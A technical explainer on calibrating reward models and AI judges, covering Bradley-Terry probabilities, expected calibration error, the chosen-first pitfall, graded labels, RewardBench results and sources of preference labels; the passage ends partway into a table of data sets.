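# Calibration of reward models: human and AI feedback, graded labels and RewardBench

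## Reward models, preference labels and calibration

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers train it on records of which responses people or other language models preferred, then use its scores in place of human judgments. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is the reward gap, and a standard formula converts that gap into the probability that an annotator would prefer one response to the other. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often annotators have the predicted preference. For example, across many pairs where the model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should prefer that response in about 70% of the pairs.

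Developers use reward models because much of what users want from a chatbot is hard to write down as a formula. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of humour in *RLHF Deciphered*, where they note that it is very hard to state criteria for a funny response that an optimiser could work on. People can still tell which of two jokes is funnier, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability. Annotators compare responses, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further, through best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

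### Where preference pairs come from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred, marked a tie, or said they couldn't compare them. The preferred clip received all of the label's weight, a tie split the weight evenly, and incomparable pairs were excluded from the data.

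With language models, people compared responses instead of clips. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a model and pick the more helpful of two responses at every turn. This produces preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels are relative to each other. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model can learn from the comparison even if all the responses are correct or all are wrong.

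Preference labels from a language model are called AI feedback. In the simplest kind, the judge model does the same task as a human labeler. It receives the question and both responses and must answer A, B or tie. In another kind, the model rates each response separately, and the responses are paired afterwards. According to *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rated the responses in the UltraFeedback data set from 1 to 10. A common method then pairs the top-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Human preferences can also be derived from scores for individual responses. The SHP data set, which Kim and colleagues also used, bases its scores on the positive and negative votes on Reddit replies.

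### From a reward gap to a probability

The step from scores to probabilities rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

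The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and since the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, the formula gives no basis for comparing a 4.2 on one prompt with a 3.1 on another. Doubling every score, however, doubles every difference and changes every probability except 0.5, so a reward model can be miscalibrated because of the scale of its scores, but not because of a constant added to all the scores for a prompt.

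To train the model, developers maximise the likelihood of the labels. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the data set. It equals 0.69 when the two scores are level, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

All of this assumes that a preference becomes more reliable as the gap grows, and that nothing else affects its reliability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this assumption as a local approximation, because real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. Christiano and colleagues had already corrected for one of these problems. Human raters make slips at a roughly constant rate, even when one option is much better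 than the other, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that correction, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one option can't exceed 0.95, however large the gap.

### Why binary labels push towards overconfidence

When a label records only which of two responses was preferred, the loss uses a target probability of 1 for that response. Kim and colleagues object to this for two reasons. If the preferred response is only slightly better, the right probability is probably well below 1. The logistic function also reaches 1 only at an infinite difference in reward, so the model can never reach the target, and training it to try can cause overfitting.

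The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which approaches zero as the gap grows but is always negative. For a single pair with a single label, widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss.

Disagreement among annotators can keep the reward gap $\Delta$ from growing without limit. Suppose 100 people label the same pair and 70 choose response A. The 30 dissenting labels add more loss as the gap widens, so the total loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, at a gap of about 0.85. In this case, binary labels produce the right probability. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves more generally that, with enough annotated comparisons, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones, up to an additive constant.

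Many preference data sets hold only one label per pair. The network then has to infer a 70/30 split between annotators from similar pairs, and a large network with enough passes over the data can memorise the individual labels instead. Near-even splits are not rare. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites a ceiling of 60 to 70% on the accuracy that any model can reach on several older preference test sets, because annotators disagree so often. On such data, a target of 1 is far from the share of annotators who would prefer the chosen response in a typical pair.

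Other factors can outweigh this tendency, however. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* plots accuracy against the score gap and compares the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Anthropic typically trained these models for a single pass over the data, which probably limited memorisation. According to Lambert, a single pass is also the most common practice.

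### Calibration and ranking accuracy

*RewardUQ* (2026) gives a compact definition. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability that $y_1$ wins. The model is calibrated if

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. It depends only on which response scores higher, whereas calibration also depends on the size of the difference between the two scores.

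Two reward models can have identical ranking accuracy but different calibration. Suppose N is a copy of reward model M with all scores multiplied by ten, so that both rank every pair alike. On 1,000 pairs where M's scores differ by 0.2, M predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scored response with probability 0.55. N's scores differ by 2 on the same pairs, which gives a probability of 0.88. If annotators prefer the higher-scored response in 550 cases, M is calibrated on these pairs and N is overconfident by 33 percentage points. If they prefer it in 880 cases, N is calibrated and M is underconfident by the same amount. If they prefer it in 700 cases, neither is calibrated. At most one of the models can be calibrated, because they predict different probabilities for the same pairs.

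A reward model can also be calibrated without being accurate. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts a 0.5 probability that the first response in each pair is preferred. This prediction is perfectly calibrated when the order of the responses is shuffled, but it doesn't help choose between them.

Calibration is also limited because it describes only averages. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecast is right on average but wrong every day. A reward model could make the same error with, for example, coding prompts and poetry prompts.

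RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark of prompts, mostly about chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model's score is a weighted average of its accuracy in ranking the chosen response above the rejected one, so random guessing gives about 50%.

Models M and N would get the same RewardBench score, but among real models, more accurate ones tend to be better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench data. ECE is the average difference between predicted probability and observed frequency over groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. The baseline model had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%, while the best of the new models had 90.9% and 5.2%. Thies and colleagues studied many reward models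 on RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor, where a model must pick the best of four responses. They found that calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with the leaderboard score, and most weakly with the results in mathematics and precise instruction following. High accuracy is therefore some evidence of good calibration, but not enough to replace measuring it.

### Label granularity

Label granularity is the number of levels an annotator can use to say which response is better and by how much.

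Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Response A gives about 93 °C and explains that the air pressure is lower there. Response B gives the same figure without an explanation. An annotator mildly prefers A.

| Scale | Available labels | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | A better, B better | A better |
| Three levels | A better, tie, B better | A better (or a tie, if the difference seems too small to count) |
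| Seven levels | −3 to +3, with 0 for a tie | +1, "A slightly better" |

If response B instead gave 100 °C, which is wrong, the two-level label would not change, but the seven-level label would move to +3, "A significantly better". A label that states the degree of a preference, as the seven-level label does, is a graded label.

The seven-level scale follows *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), where labels run from −K to K, here with K = 3. Lambert also describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which rules out ties. He notes that annotators' labels are usually collapsed into chosen and rejected before training, which discards the degree of preference and may waste useful information. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), reward models learned better as labels went from two levels to three to five. However, the experimenters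 sampled the finer labels from a probability model, so it is still unclear how consistently people would use the extra levels.

A grade measures how much better an annotator thinks one response is, which is different from the probability that annotators will prefer it. If two responses are identical except for one typo, nearly every annotator will pick the clean one but call it only slightly better. The Bradley-Terry model represents both the strength and the reliability of a preference with a single number, the difference between the two responses' rewards. Any method that converts grades into soft labels (training targets between 0 and 1) therefore has to assume some relation between strength and reliability.

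### Decisions that need a probability

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so multiplying every score by ten does not change which response is chosen. Reinforcement learning also depends on the scale of the scores. In Anthropic's 2022 set-up, the algorithm maximised the reward model's score minus $\lambda$ times a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect there as dividing $\lambda$ by ten, so an error of scale changes how far the language model may drift. If the scores are calibrated, a given rise in reward also predicts how often people will prefer the new responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* restricts this to the range of scores in the calibration study, and reports worse calibration at the high scores towards which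 optimisation pushes the responses.

Filtering is a more common case. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on real conversations with users and maps its score gaps to probabilities that are off by less than 3% on average. Discarding every prediction with a gap below 0.2 raised accuracy to 87% and kept about half of the pairs. Keeping the more confident half requires only that larger gaps go with fewer errors, but choosing a cutoff that will reach a target accuracy on new data requires calibrated probabilities.

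Calibration also matters when extra computation is reserved for uncertain comparisons. In *CAMEL* (2026), a judge model first gives a quick verdict of A or B, then reasons at greater length if its confidence is low. Its confidence measure is the absolute value of $\log(P(A)/P(B))$, which equals the size of the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Choosing a cut-off requires knowing how many of the quick verdicts accepted at that cut-off would be wrong.

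Uncertainty can also guide which pairs to label next. Christiano and colleagues sent annotators the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, a measure of uncertainty they called crude, and found that this hurt performance on some tasks. A more recent paper, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), also chooses pairs by uncertainty, and measures calibration error as well as learning performance.

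Some decisions concern a single response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists whether a response is safe to display among the questions that need a fast, well-calibrated answer. A Bradley-Terry score can't answer this question on its own because the scores have no fixed zero, so a cut-off of 1.5 might be strict on one prompt and lax on another. Whoever uses the score has to fit the cut-off to examples with known outcomes and check that it holds across different kinds of prompt.

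## Measuring calibration on pairs of responses

To test a reward model's calibration, the tester uses the model to score both responses in each of a set of held-out preference pairs. The tester applies the logistic function to the difference between the two scores to get the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. The tester then groups pairs with similar probabilities and compares the average probability in each group with how often that response was actually preferred.

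In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the model gives its higher-scored response a 0.9 probability of being preferred in 60 pairs and a 0.6 probability in the other 40. Annotators preferred that response in 48 of the 60 pairs (0.8) and 24 of the 40 (0.6). The model is therefore overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group, while its probability matches the observed frequency in the second.

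A reliability diagram plots these results, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here (0.6, 0.6) lies on it and (0.9, 0.8) lies below it. ECE is the weighted average of the vertical distances from the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|f_g - \bar p_g\big| = \frac{60}{100}\,|0.8-0.9| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.6-0.6| = 0.06,$$

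where $n_g$ is the number of pairs in group $g$, $f_g$ the observed frequency and $\bar p_g$ the average predicted probability. Real predictions take many different values, so testers commonly cut the range from 0 to 1 into ten groups of equal width.

Doubling all of this model's scores would turn its 0.9 predictions into 0.988 and its 0.6 predictions into 0.692, which raises ECE to 0.15 and leaves ranking accuracy at 72%. An ECE therefore describes a model together with a rule for turning its scores into probabilities. The figure of 2.76% in *WildReward*, for example, comes after fitting a curve $\sigma(a \cdot \text{gap} + b)$ to the score gaps, and the unfitted gaps could give a quite different number. (Anyone who fits such a curve to pairs should fix $b$ at zero. Otherwise the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A don't add up to 1.)

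*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a calibration figure of 5.2% for its best model, but this isn't comparable with an ECE for preference probabilities. It comes from sorting scores into three tiers (bad, normal and good) and checking the tiers against labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

### When the chosen response always comes first

Preference data sets usually store the chosen response first. If a tester then compares the predicted probability that the first response wins with how often it won, the observed frequency will be 1 in every group. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out this problem and describe a fix in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*.

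In the 100 pairs above, the chosen response has a predicted probability of 0.9 in 48 pairs, 0.1 in 12, 0.6 in 24 and 0.4 in 16. The observed frequency is 1 in all four groups, so the calculation gives 0.348 instead of 0.06. This calculation also favours overconfident models. If the tester multiplied all the scores by a huge number, every probability would move to nearly 0 or 1. The faulty figure would then fall from 0.348 to 0.28, while the correct ECE would rise from 0.06 to 0.28.

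Shen and colleagues fix this by adding a flipped copy of each pair, with the rejected response first and the outcome recorded as 0 instead of 1. The 0.9 group then has 60 rows with 48 wins, and a matching 0.1 group has 60 rows with 12 wins. The 0.6 and 0.4 groups have 40 rows each, with 24 and 16 wins, so ECE is 0.06. Alternatively, one can use the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and count how often the higher-scored response is the chosen one, as in the worked example. Both methods give the same ECE, but the flipped copies cover the whole range from 0 to 1, while the larger probability covers only the range from 0.5 to 1.

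*RewardUQ* uses flipped copies, and its appendix explains why the resulting diagrams look unusual. Every point has a partner on the opposite side of the centre, so (0.9, 0.8) goes with (0.1, 0.2). An overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve.

The methods can give different results for two reasons. First, with an odd number of equal-width groups, the middle group straddles 0.5 and contains both copies of each of its pairs. Its average prediction and observed frequency are both exactly 0.5 whatever the model predicted, which hides any error in that group. An even number of groups avoids this. Second, the two scores in a pair can be exactly equal. The larger-probability method has to count such a pair as half right. If it counted the pair as wrong, a model that gave every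 response the same score would have an ECE of 0.5 instead of the correct value of 0.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Since a model can reach an ECE of 0 by predicting 0.5 for everything, ECE needs a companion that also gives credit for telling pairs apart. Log loss and the Brier score both do this. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. On single labels it is the usual training loss, computed on test pairs. The Brier score is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome,

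$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - z_i)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the predicted preference held and 0 if it did not. Lower is better for both.

The table applies all three measures to the 100 pairs.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| Same model with 0.9 lowered to 0.8 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.569 |
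| Same model with all scores doubled | 0.15 | 0.217 | 0.812 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The model that always predicts 0.5 has the same ECE as the corrected model and a lower ECE than the original, but its Brier score and log loss are worse than the original's. The original model's Brier score splits into 0.006 from miscalibration and 0.192 that would remain after perfect correction. Most of the score reflects how hard the pairs are to predict, so the Brier score alone is a poor measure of calibration.

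Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. With doubled scores, each of the 12 errors in the larger group adds 4.4 to the total loss, which is then higher than for a model that has learned nothing, even though 72% of the pairs are still in the right order. A single near-certain error can dominate the average, so some testers limit how extreme a probability can be. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which studies how to combine the verdicts of many judges, clips all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so one error can add at most 6.9.

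Neither score needs groups. The chosen-first problem doesn't affect them either, because swapping the responses and the label together leaves each pair's contribution unchanged. A sensible report gives the reliability diagram, ECE and at least one of these two scores. ECE alone can improve for bad reasons. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, it fell when they flipped some of the training labels.

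### Groups and sample size

Wide groups can hide errors. If annotators had agreed with the model in 30 of the 40 pairs in the 0.6 group, instead of 24, the model would be underconfident by 15 points in that group and overconfident by 10 in the other, for an ECE of 0.12. If all 100 pairs were merged into one group, the average prediction and the observed frequency would both be 0.78, and ECE would be 0.

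Narrow groups have the opposite problem. Each contains few pairs, so its observed frequency differs from the true rate by chance, and these errors don't cancel because ECE adds up absolute differences. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an ECE above 0 on a finite sample. With 60 pairs at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, its ECE would average about 0.04, so the 0.06 in the worked example is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.004.

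The upward bias of ECE on small samples affects real benchmarks. JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively correct answers, has 350 pairs in the version that *Calibrate, Don't Curate* uses. Half of them are used to fit the calibration method, which leaves 175 for evaluation. If a perfectly calibrated judge's confidence were spread evenly over five groups between 0.5 and 1, its ECE on 175 pairs would still average about 0.05. Repeating the split 100 times, as the paper does, makes the result less dependent on any one split but doesn't remove the upward bias, because every evaluation half is equally small. For RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs, the same figure is about 0.02.

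Flipped copies double the number of rows without adding information. A tester who computes error bars by resampling should therefore resample each pair together with its flipped copy, and if several pairs share a prompt, resample them as a group.

Some measures avoid fixed groups. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, note that ECE is sensitive to the width of the groups and rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic. They sort the predictions $S_1 < \dots < S_n$ by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction,

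$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (R_j - S_j)\,W_j,$$

where $R_j$ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight $W_j$ equals $S_j$, so that confident verdicts count for more. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of the running total minus the lowest. For a calibrated judge the total stays near zero, while a long run of overconfident predictions drags it down.

The choice of measure can change which method appears better calibrated. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues compared ways of getting a confidence from a judge built on Llama 8B. Sampling its verdict repeatedly scored much better on the Kuiper statistic than asking it to state its confidence (0.077 against 0.205, where lower is better), but the two were about equal on ECE (0.193 and 0.188). This may be because errors of opposite sign at different confidence levels can cancel in the Kuiper statistic's running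 total but not in ECE.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another alternative to grouping, called rankECE. In tests on four sentiment classifiers with 50,000 Yelp reviews, rankECE approximated a squared-error version of the true calibration error more robustly than grouping did. This advantage may not carry over to preference pairs, although grouping has the same weakness there.

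How a tester combines categories matters too. *RewardUQ* computes ECE within each RewardBench category and then averages the categories. Pooling all the pairs first would let overconfidence in, say, chat offset underconfidence in safety. With the stricter calculation, most of the models it tested still had an ECE below 0.1. Smaller models made many predictions close to 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when they did commit to one response. (*RewardUQ* also tests the confidence bounds that some models put around their predictions, which is a separate question.)

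### What the probabilities are checked against

All of these calculations treat the label as the truth, so the meaning of an ECE depends on where the labels came from. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 maths problems, each with a correct but terse solution and a well-presented one with a mistake in it. If 70% of people would prefer the correct solution in each pair, a prediction of 0.7 matches human preferences exactly. But the benchmark always labels the correct solution as chosen, so the observed frequency is 1 and a model that predicts 0.7 looks underconfident by 30 points. A model that predicted 0.99 would look almost perfectly calibrated, although it would overestimate the share of people who prefer the correct solution by 29 points.

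Both results are valid. A developer should test against verified answers to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and against users' judgments to estimate the probability that a user will like it. It is a mistake to measure one of these probabilities and report it as the other.

Majority votes cause a milder version of the same problem. If 70% of people prefer response A and a benchmark sets the label by a majority vote of five annotators, A wins 84% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.7 then looks underconfident by 14 points. Dropping pairs that annotators disagreed on has a similar effect, because it removes the cases where a prediction near 0.5 would have been right.

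Collecting one label per pair, from an annotator drawn at random, avoids this distortion. If people split 70/30 in favour of A on each of 1,000 pairs, about 70% of the labels will favour A, which matches a model's prediction of 0.7. But the labels would also match that prediction if everybody preferred A in 700 of the pairs and B in the other 300, so the test does not distinguish a divided population from one that is unanimous on every pair.

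Repeated annotation is needed to tell whether opinion splits 70/30 on every pair or is unanimous on each one. Two independent labels per pair are enough to show the overall pattern, because two annotators would agree on 58% of the pairs in the first case and 100% in the second. Measuring the split on an individual pair takes many more labels. Even with ten annotators, a share near 70% has a standard error of about 14 points.

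Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that an AI judge should learn the full distribution of preferences in a target population, because a single forced label misrepresents subjective tasks. The result of a calibration test therefore depends on the choice of population. Dividing people into ever finer groups can't settle that choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very fine groups may have too little training data. It instead represents the population with a collection of reward functions whose combined prediction for each pair must match the share of annotators who prefer each response.

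### Pairs, best of four and full rankings

RewardBench 2 gives four responses per prompt, so a model's scores there imply several kinds of probability. Thies and colleagues define calibration separately for pairs, for the best response (top-1 calibration) and for the complete order (full-ranking calibration). The usual bridge from scores to these probabilities is the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two items. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the probability that response $i$ is the best is

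$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j}}.$$

The formula gives the probability that a response is ranked first. The probability of a complete order is the product of these probabilities, each calculated after removing the responses already ranked. With two responses, the formula reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

Thies and colleagues prove that full-ranking calibration implies both pairwise and top-1 calibration. They also prove that neither pairwise nor top-1 calibration implies the other, and that neither implies full-ranking calibration. In one of their examples, the six possible orders of three items, A, B and C, are equally likely. A model gives probability 1/3 to ABC, 1/3 to CBA, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Its pairwise probabilities are all 1/2, which is correct, but it puts A first with probability 5/12 instead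 of 1/3.

A set of scores could not produce that particular model, but score-based models can fail in a similar way. Suppose B and C are nearly identical, and half of people prefer A to both while the other half prefer either one to A. A reward model that scores all three equally correctly predicts 0.5 for every pair. But it also implies that A has a one-third chance of being best, when half of people would put A first. This matters for best-of-n sampling, where many of the n responses may be nearly identical.

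In an experiment with rankings of films and political parties, Thies and colleagues found that good calibration on pairs did not carry over to complete rankings. A method that learned each pair of items separately was the best calibrated on pairs. But when they converted its pairwise probabilities into a Plackett-Luce model over complete rankings, that model was poorly calibrated.

ECE measures calibration poorly for longer rankings. Fifteen films have more than a trillion possible orders, so nearly every predicted probability is tiny, and so is its distance from the observed frequency. ECE then approaches 0 almost regardless of the model's quality. Thies and colleagues recommend starting with pairs. If ECE is high for pairs, for example above 0.1, the model can't be calibrated for longer rankings either. If it is acceptable, the tester can move on to triples.

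Their study of reward models uses top-1 calibration, which matches the task in RewardBench 2. They took the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry reward models and left out two that used quantile regression, whose outputs don't work as Plackett-Luce scores. They also dropped the Ties category, where a prompt can have several correct answers. For each remaining prompt, they computed four probabilities, one per response. They then pooled the probabilities across prompts and sorted them into ten bins of equal width.

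The formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores, without exponentiating them. Applied directly to raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it gives "probabilities" of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and adding 1 to every score changes them all. The paper notes elsewhere that models often output the logarithm of the quantity the formula needs. Exponentiating the scores first gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which are proper probabilities and agree with Bradley-Terry on every pair.

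Pooling the four responses also gives a smaller ECE than measuring top choices alone. If a model gives its top choice a probability of 0.95, divides the other 0.05 equally among the other three, and picks the correct response for 80% of prompts, its confidence in its top choice is 15 points too high. But three quarters of the pooled predictions are for the other responses, whose probabilities are only 5 points too low, so the pooled ECE is 7.5%. A top-1 ECE from RewardBench 2 should therefore not be compared with a pairwise ECE from RewardBench.

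Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with leaderboard score, and less strongly with the score in any single category. Among the categories, the correlation was highest for Focus and Safety and much lower for Math and Precise Instruction Following, the two weakest. Focus tests whether a reward model can detect off-topic responses, and Precise Instruction Following tests whether it can detect responses that break a checkable constraint. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in Focus and Safety comes in degrees, which a model's confidence can reflect, while a small error in a proof or a word count makes the whole response wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

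Part of the correlation may also be automatic. If every model put nearly all of its probability on its top choice, its pooled ECE would be about half its error rate, so the most accurate model would necessarily have the lowest ECE. The more overconfident the models are, the closer they come to this case. Rescaling changes ECE but not rank, so the correlation reflects how developers currently train and release these models and doesn't guarantee that a new model will fit the pattern.

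### Judges that write a verdict

Many AI judges write "A" or "B" instead of giving scores, so there is no reward gap to convert. If the judge answers at once, a tester can read the probabilities it assigned to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at the position of the verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the calculation for yes-or-no verdicts, and for pairs it becomes

$$p(A) = \frac{q(A)}{q(A) + q(B)},$$

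where $q(A)$ is the total probability of all tokens that count as a verdict for A, such as versions with and without a leading space. The written verdict keeps only one bit of this information. The method needs access to token probabilities, and the commercial interface that *Auditing the Judge* examined returns only the 20 most likely tokens.

The order of the responses can affect the judge's verdict. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore asks the judge twice, swapping the responses the second time, and averages the two probabilities for the same response. If a judge gives response A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.70. The confidence is the larger of this average and its complement, as with reward gaps. In most of their tests, this gave a lower ECE than asking once.

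A tester can also ask the judge how confident it is. Badshah and colleagues tried this on RewardBench with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.210 for the token probability from a single reading. The verdicts were the same in both cases and 75.7% were correct, so stated confidence seems the better choice.

A second measure, AUROC, gives the opposite result. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart. Token probability scored 0.727 and stated confidence 0.496. The judge's stated confidence was roughly right on average but didn't help separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, a problem that ECE misses, as in the example table of 100 pairs. The same happened on two other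 benchmarks of human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

The wording of the question may matter, however. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that A is better than B and compared the answers with token probabilities on 490 pairs. Stated probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of those pairs. Token probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.98, but A won only 61%. Across five probability groups, the average error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight every group equally, however few pairs it contains, so they are not ECEs. The stated probabilities were still informative here: A won 12% of the pairs in the lowest group and 76% in the highest.

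Token probabilities work less well for judges that reason before answering. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge states it, so the final token may have a probability near 1 even if another attempt would have ended differently. Repeated sampling addresses this by running the judge several times and using the share of runs that favour A instead. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 runs and got the best results with 10, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the output is).

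Ten runs still give a coarse estimate. If a judge would choose A in 70% of all possible runs, the share in ten runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 tasks and found that it took 11 runs on average for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Repeated runs only show which response the judge usually picks, and a judge that picks A every time can still be wrong.

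Radharapu and colleagues also trained probes, linear models that use a judge's internal activations at the last token to predict whether its verdict is correct. They trained them with the Brier score on PPE, a data set with one part based on human preferences and another on verifiably correct answers. The probes were not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges they tested, neither of which was specially trained for judging.

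| Judge and method | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Qwen 32B, majority share of 10 runs | 0.065 | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 32B, probe | 0.077 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |
| Llama 70B, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Llama 70B, majority share of 10 runs | 0.223 | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
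| Llama 70B, probe | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

For Qwen, repeated sampling beat stated confidence by a wide margin on the human preference part of PPE but did worse than it on the correctness part. The two parts also use different prompts, so the kind of label may not be the whole reason, but someone who tested on only one part would have chosen the wrong method for the other. For Llama, repeated sampling was the worst method on everything except RewardBench. The judge tended to repeat the same verdict whether or not it was correct.

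The order of the methods reverses on RewardBench, where stated confidence does very well and the probes do worst. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark being easy, because a judge that always claims to be about 95% sure is well calibrated wherever it is right 95% of the time. In their most extreme case, the stated confidence of a Llama 8B judge trained for the task had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench. The probes were more cautious, which hurt their calibration on RewardBench and helped it on the harder JudgeBench. A judge that is sure of everything can thus have a low ECE on an easy benchmark, and detecting this requires testing it on pairs as hard as those it will judge in use.

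## Choosing human or AI annotators

A reward model's probabilities describe the preferences of whoever labelled its training data. Developers can pay people to compare responses, have a language model compare them, reuse votes that people cast for other reasons, or combine these sources. Labels from all of these sources contain errors, and the kind of error matters more for calibration than the number.

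### Where the labels come from

HH-RLHF is the public data set from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each pair of responses has one label, given by the crowdworker who was chatting with the model. At one stage, about 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic didn't expect workers to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken links.

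SHP uses votes on Reddit replies, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4. A more recent approach starts from existing labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources and used people, language models and reward models to check them. They kept 26 million pairs, of which people fully verified fewer than 500,000.

| Data set | Size | Responses compared | Labels |
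|---|---|---|---|
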